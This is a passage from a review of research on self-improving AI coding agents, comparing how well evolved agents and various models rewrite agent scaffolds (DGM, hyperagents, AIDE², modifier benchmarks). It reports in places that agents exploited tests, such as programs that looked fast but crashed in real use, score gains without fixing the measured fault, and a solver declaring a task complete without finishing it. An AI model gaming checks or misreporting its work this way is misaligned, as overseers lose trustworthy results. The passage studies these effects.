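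This is a sensible way to find good modifiers, although it favors agents whose own scores were unluckily low. But it means the experiment started with agents already known to have productive descendants, and then confirmed that they were productive elsewhere. To test coupling, Zhang and colleagues would also have had to transfer the highest scorers, or agents with a range of scores, and check whether those that did better on the original tasks had a higher imp@50.

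The evolved meta agents' advantage also shrank in a longer test. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on the grading task for 200 iterations and let the meta agents keep changing. The system reached a median of 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720) when it started from the evolved hyperagents, and 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) when it started from the first hyperagent, which began with a one-sentence prompt. The difference is three solutions out of 100 and is not significant.

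Zhang and colleagues take the higher median as a sign that improvements can accumulate from one run to the next, and they note that gains get harder near the top of a scale. Another comparison makes the case for compounding look weaker. The evolved meta agents reached 0.630 in 50 attempts while frozen, and 0.640 when they had four times as many iterations and could keep improving themselves. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and tests never change.

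### AIDE² and its two loops

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent that evolved to be good at research tasks is also better at running the search that produced it. They use a grading experiment to test whether a better meta agent exists. Their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, consists of two loops.

For each task in the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measure to improve, such as the accuracy of a trained model. It writes new versions, tests them and decides which one to work on next, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. It then submits one version, which the system scores on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average score over all the tasks.

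In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of the research agents so far and rewrites the best one. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the new best agent. Both loops improve code by trial and error, but in the outer loop that code is a research agent.

The grading tasks come from three families: training models, writing heuristic algorithms for contest problems, and "harness engineering", in which the agent improves another agent's prompts, context management and feedback loops. An agent's grade therefore partly measures how well it improves scaffolds, which the DGM's benchmark scores do not measure directly.

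The main run took eight days and tried 99 rewrites. Seven of them raised the best grade, which went from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, had a grade of 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the best agent on the scores that agents can see, so grading on hidden data affected which rewrites were accepted.

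The production agent also ran the outer loop throughout the main run, using Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents used Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the code to edit next, but no evolved agent did any of the editing. In the terms of the DGM experiments, the modifier was fixed, and the search made steady progress without any improvement in self-modification skill.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested several agents on benchmarks that had not influenced the search. AIDE₀ is the starting agent, and AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85.

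| Agent | Heuristics contests (ALE-Bench) | Model training (MLE-Bench) | Research code (FML-Bench) | Weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

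The gains carried over to new tasks. AIDE₄₇ beat the production agent by more than four standard errors on the contests and by about two and a half on model training. The two agents performed equally well on research code. The weather results come from one task with three runs per agent.

The evolved agents also cheated less. On 38 combinations of a graphics-chip program and a model that uses it, Srikanth and colleagues counted how often an agent's program looked fast in isolation but crashed or lost most of its speed in real use. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the production agent. The gap between AIDE₈₅ and the production agent is only about three cases, but there is no sign here that the evolved agents earned their higher grades by learning to exploit tests.

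### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues argue that self-improvement can speed up only if an evolved agent runs the outer loop better than the agent that discovered it. Their "ignition test" compares the two. AIDE₄₇ and the production agent each ran the outer loop three times, for 50 steps per run. All six runs started from AIDE₄₇'s own code, so both agents were trying to improve the same thing.

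It is also the closest these studies come to a direct test of coupling, because AIDE₄₇ had already done better at improving programs on the held-out benchmarks. It was clearly ahead on two of them and at least level on the rest. If skill at improving programs brought equal skill at improving research agents, AIDE₄₇ should have won.

Having AIDE₄₇ do the modifying did not raise the average final grade, which was 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the production agent. Runs with AIDE₄₇ got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, and runs with the production agent after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to establish a difference in either speed or final grade, and conclude only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse.

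This test could easily have missed a real difference. Suppose final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, an invented but plausible figure. With three runs on each side, the averages would have to differ by about 0.02 to be statistically significant, and the whole main run gained only 0.075. Noise also enters at every step, since a rewrite that gets a lucky grade becomes the version all later ones must beat.

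There may also have been little left to gain. In the main run, the production agent continued from AIDE₄₇ for about 50 more steps and finished at 0.778, and both sides of the ignition test ended at almost the same level. If research agents built on Gemini 3 Flash can't score much above 0.78 on these tasks, a better modifier would reach that score sooner but finish no higher, and the number of steps would be a more useful measure than the final score.

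The choice of model may also have hidden an advantage of AIDE₄₇, which evolved around Gemini 3 Flash, while the outer loop in the main run used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7. Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE₈₅ with other models and found that its lead over AIDE₀ depended on the task. With Claude Fable 5, the lead persisted on the contests but fell within one standard error on model training. A strong model may need less help from its scaffold, in which case two modifiers using the same strong model would perform alike even if one scaffold was better.

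Even with these weaknesses, the result counts against a tight link between coding ability and self-improvement. The setting was favourable for finding one, because the two loops have the same form and the grade included work on scaffolds. An advantage as large as AIDE₄₇'s on the contests should have been visible, though a modest one could have gone undetected.

### Coupling inside coding and outside it

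Outside coding, the hyperagent experiments show that skill at a task and skill at self-modification can be separated. When Zhang and colleagues paired an evolved meta agent with an unevolved task agent, the meta agent kept nearly all of its value, while most evolved task agents were of little use without it. This is expected, because the program keeps the two jobs in different files. More surprisingly, a search that used only task scores still produced much better modifiers. This can happen when children inherit the modifier along with everything else. A loop may therefore improve at self-modification even if the two skills do not overlap, provided that it runs for enough generations and begins with a poor modifier.

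Within coding, the evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. STOP's evolved improver was better than the original at modifying several kinds of programs, so scaffold changes can raise that skill, but nobody compared the two at improving an improver. AIDE₄₇ was also tested at improving an improver, in its own domain, and showed no clear advantage. The hyperagents' Polyglot scores were no better than the DGM's. These results don't rule out a loose link between coding ability and the ability to self-improve, and GPT-3.5's broken improvers suggest that a loop needs a certain level of coding ability to work at all.

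The better modifiers had often gained skills other than coding. STOP's evolved improvers searched more cleverly, and the hyperagents had begun to keep records of earlier attempts. *Skill^∞* (2026) describes a system that refines written instructions for agents. The modifier's weak point was inspecting and choosing among candidates it had already tested, not diagnosing failures. One of the system's changes to the modifier's instructions raised its score from 0.55 to 0.83. Across 83 optimisations, the refined modifier accepted 54% of the candidates that tied with the current best, compared with 83% before. An agent that fixes bugs one at a time, and submits only one fix for each, gets little practice at judging when to accept a tie.

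Researchers could run the missing experiment by taking five agents from one DGM archive, with Polyglot scores spread between 14% and 38%, freezing each as a modifier, and measuring its imp@50 five times on the same starting agent. Testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks costs about $5 by the DGM paper's estimate, so testing all 1,250 new versions would cost at most about $6,250, plus the cost of writing them. The testing cost would be less than a third of the cost of the DGM's main SWE-bench run.

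## Does a stronger model write better modifications?

Comparing five agents from one DGM archive would test different scaffolds around a single model. Developers can also try to improve a modifier by giving it a better model, since self-modification skill depends on both the modifier's weights θ and its scaffold Σ. Coding and self-modification are coupled across scaffolds if, with θ fixed, the scaffolds that make an agent a better coder also make it a better modifier. They are coupled across models if, with Σ fixed, the models that are better at coding are also better at self-modification.

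A loop like the DGM can build on its own gains only through coupling across scaffolds, because its models never change during a run. Coupling across models affects whether each new generation of models will speed up the search, and whether a strong modifier is worth its price. DGM and HGM runs that pair a cheap solver with a stronger modifier rely on the assumption that it is. STOP provides evidence about coupling across models because it compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. *Beneath the Surface* does not, because the four pools of agents that Wang and colleagues tested, in which the top scorer never yielded the largest gain, all ran on GPT-5.4.

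### Seven models as modifiers

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, varied the solver and the modifier independently. In their loop, the solver attempts a batch of tasks, the modifier reads the records and edits the scaffold, and the solver attempts the next batch with the edited version. For a solver f and a modifier e, they define:

gain(f, e) = score of f with the scaffold that e produced − score of f with the starting scaffold

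updating gain(e) = average of gain(f, e) over three solvers

benefit gain(f) = largest gain(f, e) over three modifiers

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B each serve as both solver and modifier in these formulas. For the updating gain, as for imp@k, every modifier starts from the same scaffold, so inherited code can't distort the measurement.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas and SkillsBench. MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that each take several calls to real online tools, and SkillsBench has 86 tasks from 11 fields, such as data analysis and audio. The modifiers mainly wrote "skills", which are files of instructions that a solver can load when it needs them.

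| Modifier | Its own SWE-bench score | Updating gain, SWE-bench | Updating gain, MCP-Atlas | Updating gain, SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
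| Qwen3.5-9B | not tested | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The best and worst modifiers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and Lin and colleagues conclude that updating is "flat in base capability". Qwen3-32B solved hardly any SWE-bench tasks itself, yet its instructions helped the solvers slightly more than Opus 4.6's did. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench and last on MCP-Atlas. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, led on SkillsBench.

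One SkillsBench task suggests how a weak model can write a skill as useful as a strong model's. The solver, Opus 4.6, had to count events in a log, but it left out a filter for events that mark a finished job and scored 0.67. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each wrote a skill for this task, and both skills listed the same five steps, including the missing filter. With either skill, the solver scored 1.0. Writing down a step that a solver missed can take much less ability than doing the whole task.

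### How far the flat result reaches

Chance alone could produce differences this small. If the test results were independent draws, the best and worst of seven equally good modifiers would typically differ by about three points on SWE-bench and MCP-Atlas, and by about six on SkillsBench. The true noise is probably lower, because all the modifiers worked with the same tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench is four tasks out of 258. The experiment found no clear difference between the modifiers, but it could have missed a real one of two or three points. That would be a large difference on MCP-Atlas, where the average gain was two points.

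Among the six models that also worked as solvers, the correlation between a model's own score on a benchmark and its updating gain there is about 0.0 on SWE-bench, 0.6 on MCP-Atlas and 0.3 on SkillsBench. With only six models, the 95% interval around 0.6 runs from about −0.4 to 0.95. On MCP-Atlas, the two strongest solvers were also the two best modifiers. It was the only benchmark where modifiers could edit the prompt and add to the memory as well as write skills. The results for the seventh model, Qwen3.5-9B, don't show whether stronger models write better modifications, because Lin and colleagues never ran it as a solver. It is small but newer than the two Qwen3 models, so it may not be the weakest of the seven.

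On SWE-bench, about four fifths of the total gain came from one solver, Qwen3-235B, while the two Claude solvers gained about two points each. Qwen3-235B rose from 20.7% to between 35% and 40% whichever model modified its scaffold, so its gain can't show which modifier is better.

The scoring also shrinks the differences between modifiers. The gain is defined by the final scaffold, but Lin and colleagues scored each task with the scaffold as it stood when the solver reached that task, so the earliest tasks benefited little or not at all. If a scaffold improves steadily over the benchmark, the measured gain is only about half of the final gain, and any difference between two modifiers is also roughly halved.

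The most important limit for the question of coupling is that the modifiers could only write instructions, not change tools or control logic. Implementing a change is the step that draws most on coding skill, and here it meant writing a page of prose. Bad instructions may mislead a solver, but they can't crash the agent as a faulty file editor can. GPT-3.5's worst failures in STOP, where it wrote improvers that damaged their own code, could not have happened here.

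### Which solvers gain

The solver mattered far more than the modifier. The last two columns give the share of SkillsBench attempts in which the solver loaded at least one skill and, of those, the share in which it followed the instructions, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Solver | SWE-bench, start | Benefit gain | SkillsBench, start | Benefit gain | Loaded a skill | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
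| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 0.0% | 5.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.7% | 1.1 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 0.0% | 7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 5.8% | 15.1 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 24.4% | 3.5 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 25.6% | 5.8 | 96% | 76% |

On SWE-bench, the mid-strength solvers gained the most. Lin and colleagues trace the weak solvers' small gains to two failures. Sometimes a weak solver never loads the skill. In one task, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the request inside a longer message, which the system rejected. At other times the solver loads the skill but doesn't follow it. One skill listed several ways of turning text into speech, to be tried until one worked. Qwen3-32B tried one, got an error, and eventually declared the task complete without trying the others. On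 a scale from 0 to 1, its adherence also fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

These measurements come from SkillsBench, where the pattern of gains was different. Qwen3-32B gained more than Qwen3-235B, although it loaded skills far less often, so the two failures don't fully explain which solvers gain. The benefit gain also overstates every solver's improvement, because it keeps only the best of three noisy results. For example, Haiku 4.5 gained 2.4 points on SWE-bench with one modifier, but its score fell slightly with the other two.

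The strongest solvers probably gained little on SWE-bench because they had little room to improve. They already solved about three quarters of the tasks, and some of the rest have faulty tests. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes a similar case on a benchmark of command-line tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 70.8% with the starting scaffold, and none of ten modified scaffolds did better.

Strong solvers can gain more than weak ones when they have more room to improve. *Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five solvers on CL-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, and none could solve more than 31% of them at the start. Three versions of Claude Opus gained between 3.7 and 4.5 points from evolved skills, while Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS gained about one point each.

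When the same model writes the modifications and solves the tasks, its gain depends on both how well it writes modifications and how much it can benefit from them. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B, the weaker coder, raised its own score by 19.3 points, and Opus 4.6 raised its own by 2.2. But Opus 4.6's modifications raised Qwen3-235B's score by 17.3 points, nearly as much as Qwen3-235B's own did, so the gap between the two models' gains doesn't show that Qwen3-235B is much better at writing modifications.

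### Exchanging the modifier between two Claude models

Wei and colleagues, many of whom also worked on Lin's study, tested all four pairings of two models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

| Solver | No changes | Sonnet 4.5 modifies | Opus 4.7 modifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.7% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 55.3% | 55.7% |

Swapping the modifiers changed the result by one or two tasks. Improvement depended on the solver, as Opus 4.7 improved with either modifier while Sonnet 4.5 got slightly worse with either. Wei and colleagues suggest that Sonnet could not reliably apply the guidance, though its losses of two to three points are within the test's error.

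This second result also looks flat, but the exchange covered only part of the modifier's job. In *Evo-Harness*, the solver examines its own failures and writes down a lesson from each. The modifier then merges and revises these lessons and drops the redundant ones. So when Opus 4.7 modified Sonnet's scaffold, Sonnet had already diagnosed the failures. The modifiers also wrote only natural-language guidance, as in most of Lin's experiments.

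### Benchmarks that score the modifier

Two benchmarks from August 2026 have models rewrite an agent's code and score the models on how much the agent improves. Both follow *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), which compared coding agents on the same task earlier that year.

In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), the modifier receives a small Python agent and may rewrite nearly all of it. It decides for itself which versions to test, within a fixed limit, and submits one, which the researchers then score on hidden tasks. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the modifier achieved:

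normalised gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The table gives averages over three runs. Every modifier used the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent. The four benchmarks cover questions about office documents, web-style research, command-line tasks and general assistance.

| Modifier | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
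| Kimi K3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On OfficeQA, the starting agent scored 34%. Opus 5 raised that to about 78% and Terra to about 51%. Across two shared scaffolds and all four benchmarks, seven of the ten pairs of models differed clearly. Opus 5 ranked first and Terra last. The winners stayed the same when Ursekar and colleagues also ran the finished agents on two solver models that had not been used in the search.

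They also tested five successive releases each of Claude Opus and GPT, from November 2025 to July 2026. Newer releases almost always achieved larger gains, and the rank correlations between release order and gain ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. This is the best evidence so far that stronger models write better modifications, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coding ability, because newer releases tend to improve at many things at once.

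A stronger model's advantage depends heavily on the agent it starts from. On GAIA, the average normalised gain was 0.31 when starting from an agent that did nothing useful, 0.16 from a well-known coding agent, and 0.02 from a working research agent. Terminal-Bench showed the same decline, and with its strongest starting agent, Sonnet 5 did best instead of Opus 5. A self-improving loop soon has a fairly good agent to modify, so the large differences between models on crude agents may overstate how much a stronger model would help later.

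*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) compared nine modifiers, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the solver throughout. The starting agent could only run shell commands and submit an answer, and it scored 29.7. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score by 16.6 points, Claude Opus 4.8 by 16.1, and Gemma-4-31B, in last place, by 6.2. Most of the gain came from search tasks, where the starting agent had no dedicated tool for searching the web. On office tasks, no modifier raised the score by more than 3.3 points.

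Each modifier had only one run, and the choice of tasks may have favoured some of them. Huang and colleagues kept tasks on which better scaffolds scored higher, judging this by 12 scaffolds written by four models. Three of those four models also competed in the benchmark and took the top three places. At least one comparison was consistent in a smaller test, where GLM-5.2 beat Qwen3.7-Max as a modifier with each of three solvers, by between 1.3 and 5.7 points.

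### Why the results differ

Lin's models scored from 3.6% to 74.2% on SWE-bench, while all five in *HarnessOpt-Bench* were recent frontier models. Yet the frontier models differed much more as modifiers, probably because their job was harder. They had to write working code, plan their own experiments and decide which version to submit. Lin's fixed loop left few of these decisions to the modifier.

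Other experiments suggest that a tightly organised procedure hides differences between models. *EvoGen-Harness* (2026) improves agents that generate images. One part of the system decides where a change is needed, a model proposes the change, and other parts check it. When only the proposing model was swapped, Qwen3.5-27B did about as well as GPT-4.1, and the stronger GPT-5.5 did modestly better. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) tested five modifier models on SWE-bench Verified. All five produced better results when the paper's method organised the past attempts than when they were shown the full history.

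However, a stronger model does not always do better when agents have more freedom. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), three coding agents improved other agents built on GPT-5.4-mini. Their results differed consistently on only one benchmark, LiveMath, where the agent running Claude Opus 5 did worst. Spending $25 on a run instead of $5 raised the score by only 0.03 on average.

Stronger models thus seem to write no better modifications when the modifier's job is easy enough for every model tested. Once a model can write a usable paragraph describing what went wrong, further ability adds little. The DGM's modifier falls between the two situations because it rewrites program code but works from a specification written by o1.

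### One model in both roles

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gave models the harder task of improving the agent they were running in. Each model started with a 49-line agent, used it to attempt 60 tasks from five benchmarks, and then used the same agent to read the records of those attempts and rewrite the agent's code. After five rounds, Xu tested the final agent on new tasks and compared it with a professional scaffold, Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models.

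| Model | Starting agent | Professional scaffold | Self-written scaffold | Change from start (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 58.9% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 59.6% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 54.3% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 54.8% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

In each family, the model that scored higher with the professional scaffold also gained more from rewriting its own scaffold. That fits coupling across models, but each model was both solver and modifier, so a small gain could also mean that the model benefits little from a better scaffold. The results with professional scaffolds help separate these explanations. GLM-5.3-Flash gained only about one point from Claude Code, so its small gain from its own changes is weak evidence of poor modification. Luna gained 8.3 points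 from Codex, so it could clearly benefit from a good scaffold, but it failed to write one.

Luna's main mistake was misdiagnosing a problem it had caused. In the first round it added a feature that deletes older messages when a conversation grows too long. The feature also deleted information that Luna still needed, including users' requests, so its attempts became longer. Luna took this as a sign that the agent was repeating useless steps, and over the next three rounds it cut the amount of history kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%.

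Luna fixed bugs about as well as Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. Luna solved 60% of the tasks with Codex and Sol solved 57%, while both solved 51% with the starting agent. Yet their gains from modifying themselves differed by about 14 points. Luna had only one run, which limits the comparison, though Sol's three runs ended within a point of one another. Xu's loop also accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it scored higher. The DGM would have tested Luna's versions and rarely built on the bad ones.

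*Evo-Bench* offers another hint that coding is not the ability that matters most. Kimi K2.7 Code, a model specialised for programming, came eighth of the nine modifiers, 0.7 points behind Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller general model. That gap is small and comes from one run of each model, but the specialist had no visible advantage.

### A general factor across models

Coding skill might still predict self-modification skill across models if both depend on a broader ability. Psychologists look for such an ability in people using factor analysis, which checks whether a few hidden variables can account for the correlations between scores on many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to the scores of 156 language models on ten common benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

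A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. If coding and self-modification have nothing in common except this factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

correlation = (loading of coding) × (loading of self-modification)

A factor that explains 75% of the variation has typical loadings of about 0.87. If coding and self-modification both had that loading, their correlation across models would be about 0.75, but if self-modification had a loading of only 0.4, it would be about 0.35. Nobody knows the real figure, because these analyses cover standard benchmarks, not how well models improve agents.

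The general factor also looks more dominant with some models and tests than with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one earlier study in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation and another, of 29 models, that found three separable factors. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Yet scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. That correlation may rest on as few as five models, but it is a reason not to assume that coding ability rises with every other ability.

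The general factor describes differences between models. The agents in a DGM archive all share one model, so the factor gives no reason to expect the better coders among them to write better modifications.

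## What the agents changed in themselves, and which skill each change serves

The agents in one archive share a model and differ only in their scaffolds, so any link between coding skill and self-modification skill within a run must come from edits to the scaffolds. An edit may help an agent solve benchmark tasks, modify agents, or both. The two skills rise together only if many of the edits that raise the benchmark score also make the agent better at modifying agents.

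The table sorts the main edits that the DGM, the hyperagents and AIDE² made. The third column gives a reasoned judgement about what each piece of code does when it runs, and the last column gives experimental evidence where there is any.

| Edit | System | Should help with | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing files by line, replacing exact text | DGM | Both | Indirect: more children that still work |
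| Another try after an empty or test-only change | DGM | Both | None |
| Several attempts, with a model choosing the best | DGM | Mainly benchmark tasks | None |
| Review checklists, notes on the robot simulator | Hyperagents | Mainly benchmark tasks | Evolved task agents alone added little to imp@50 |
| Performance tracker, memory of past versions | Hyperagents | Mainly self-modification | Evolved meta agents kept nearly all of their imp@50, but nobody tested these parts separately |
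| Choice among drafting strategies, short prompts, failure memory | AIDE² | Both, but unequally | The ignition test found no clear advantage |

### Editing tools

Zhang and colleagues print the code changes that led to the DGM's best SWE-bench agent. One of them lets the agent view a chosen range of lines in a file, with line numbers. The next swaps the command that overwrites whole files for one that replaces an exact piece of text.

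These tools should help with both jobs, because both involve small changes to existing files. The agent's main file had about 275 lines at this stage, and with the old editor, the model had to write out the whole file to change one line. Better tools may also be one reason more of the DGM's children worked than the fixed modifier's.

An earlier change gives the agent up to three tries at a task. If a try changes no files, or only test files, the code restores the project and starts again with a warning in the prompt. The code makes no exception for self-modification, so a parent that changes nothing in its own source also gets another try.

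The rule recognises test files by paths that begin with `tests/` or `test_`, or that end in `_test.py`. This suits the agent's own repository, as well as Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, the only two projects in the first 60 benchmark tasks. But the astronomy library Astropy keeps its tests in folders deep inside the package, so the rule would miss them and accept a change that touched only those tests. Testing on the first 60 tasks could not have exposed this gap. The agent may simply have followed a common naming convention.

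### Several attempts and a judge

Later in the same run, the DGM's agents began to make several complete attempts at a task and have another model choose the best one. This can raise a benchmark score considerably without making any single attempt better. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

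With p = 0.3 and three attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is about 66%. A judge that picks a correct attempt four times out of five when there is one would bring the score to about 53%. The actual gain is smaller because real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

If an agent writes three versions of a change to its scaffold to keep the best, a few quick tests can't show which one would solve the most tasks. Darzi and colleagues also found that the text of an edit predicted only a little of its effect. Making repeated attempts is therefore mainly a benchmark skill, unless the agent can test each version properly.

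Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the DGM's higher-scoring agents also cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Part of the rise from 20% to 50% may therefore come from extra computing at test time, which the starting agent could also have used.

### The hyperagents' records of past versions

The hyperagents' task agents acquired knowledge about their own domains, which should not help an agent modify software. For paper review, they replaced instructions to be "rigorous" with a procedure in several stages, with checklists and decision rules. For robot rewards, they built up notes on which variables the simulator accepts and how to scale a reward.

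Their meta agents acquired something different. According to *Hyperagents*, one hyperagent wrote a performance tracker that saves every version's number, domain and score to a file. It also calculates a trend:

trend = average of the last five scores − average of the five before them

The tracker computes the trend by subtracting the average score of the previous five versions from that of the last five. If those averages are 0.55 and 0.60, the trend is +0.05. With fewer than ten scores, it returns no trend. The tracker is useful only when an agent is deciding what to change next, not when it is reviewing a paper. Even then, the trend can mislead, because the search picks parents from across its archive. Five consecutive versions may come from unrelated branches, and the trend may fall just because the search picked weaker parents.

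The persistent memory stores conclusions as well as numbers. One entry compares two earlier versions of a paper reviewer. Version 55 judged 63% of the papers correctly but accepted only 25%, while version 64 judged 61% correctly and accepted 53%. The entry includes a suggestion to combine version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's balance. A later entry records that version 66 had overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers and judging 52% correctly. The meta agent then wrote explicit criteria for rejection and set itself a target of 62–64% accuracy.

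The difference between 63% and 61% is well within the error of a test on 100 papers, so accuracy alone would have given the search no useful information about these two versions. The acceptance rates differ by far more than chance would explain, and they show what to fix. Fixing a bug in Django rarely requires comparing many earlier attempts in this way.

Zhang and colleagues credit such features with the hyperagents' success in a new domain, but this is their interpretation of the code. Their swap experiment exchanged whole meta agents, so it didn't measure what the tracker or the memory contributes on its own. That would require deleting one of them from an evolved meta agent and measuring imp@50 again.

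*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) separates changes by purpose, using two sets of files. One set holds the scaffold that plays text-based games, and the other holds the strategy for choosing, developing and keeping new versions of that scaffold. The same model edits both, at separate stages. Before each round of changes to the scaffold, the model must write down what it expects to improve and what result would prove it wrong. Researchers can therefore tell from an edit's location which job it was meant to help with, but they still need an experiment to learn whether it did.

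### How AIDE²'s agent searches

AIDE₈₅, the final agent of AIDE²'s main run, changed how it searches for better programs. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program, so nearly everything it wrote descended from one draft. Srikanth and colleagues describe how AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among five drafting strategies, such as a conservative one and one that rewrites aggressively. On most steps it chooses a strategy by UCB1, a standard rule for "bandit" problems, which are named after slot machines with unknown payouts. In its usual form, the rule picks the option with the highest value of:

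average score + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the strategy. Suppose that after 20 steps one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 12 tries and another has averaged 0.60 over two. Their values are about 1.41 and 2.33, so the agent chooses the second, which has had fewer tries. On the other 30% of steps, it draws a strategy at random, favouring those whose best single result is highest. It then develops the best program written under the chosen strategy. Every five steps, it also continues the best program overall under a different strategy, which helps when the leading approach has stopped improving.

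AIDE₈₅ also shortened its prompts. The starting agent put the full history of earlier programs and their output into each prompt, whereas AIDE₈₅ includes only a short summary. By the end of a run, its typical prompt was about a seventh as long as the starting agent's on the model-training tasks and about a fiftieth as long on the programming contests. When at least 15% of its programs fail to run, AIDE₈₅ also includes up to three recurring error messages in the prompt so that the model can avoid those errors.

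Modifying a research agent is also a search through versions of a program, so all these changes could help with it, though perhaps not equally. On the benchmark tasks, each agent has a fixed dollar budget, so shorter prompts leave money for more attempts. In the outer loop, where the program being revised is itself a research agent, testing a new version costs far more than writing it. The ignition test also gave both sides 50 steps regardless of cost, so an edit that made each step cheaper would not have allowed more steps. This may be one reason the test found no clear advantage, although it used AIDE₄₇, which may have lacked some of AIDE₈₅'s features.

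At least one of AIDE₈₅'s changes never affected which program the agent selected when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on finished runs. The change lowers each program's score according to its distance from the median of the top programs, apparently to avoid picking a lucky outlier. If the median were 0.70 and the penalty were half the distance, for example, programs that scored 0.90 and 0.72 would get 0.80 and 0.71, so the first would still score higher. Srikanth and colleagues also say it is unclear which parts of the evolved agents improve performance and which are leftovers.

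### Raising the score without raising either skill

Goodhart's law states that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. A search that keeps high-scoring agents will keep any edit that raises the score, even if the edit improves neither coding nor self-modification. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the DGM produced an agent that raised its score without fixing the fault the score was supposed to measure.

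To find out how common such gains are, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gains of evolved scaffolds into three parts. They gave the starting scaffold as much computing per task as the evolved one used, and they disabled any shortcuts they could find in the evolved one:

extra computing = start with more computing − start

overfitting = evolved − evolved without shortcuts

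remainder = evolved without shortcuts − start with more computing
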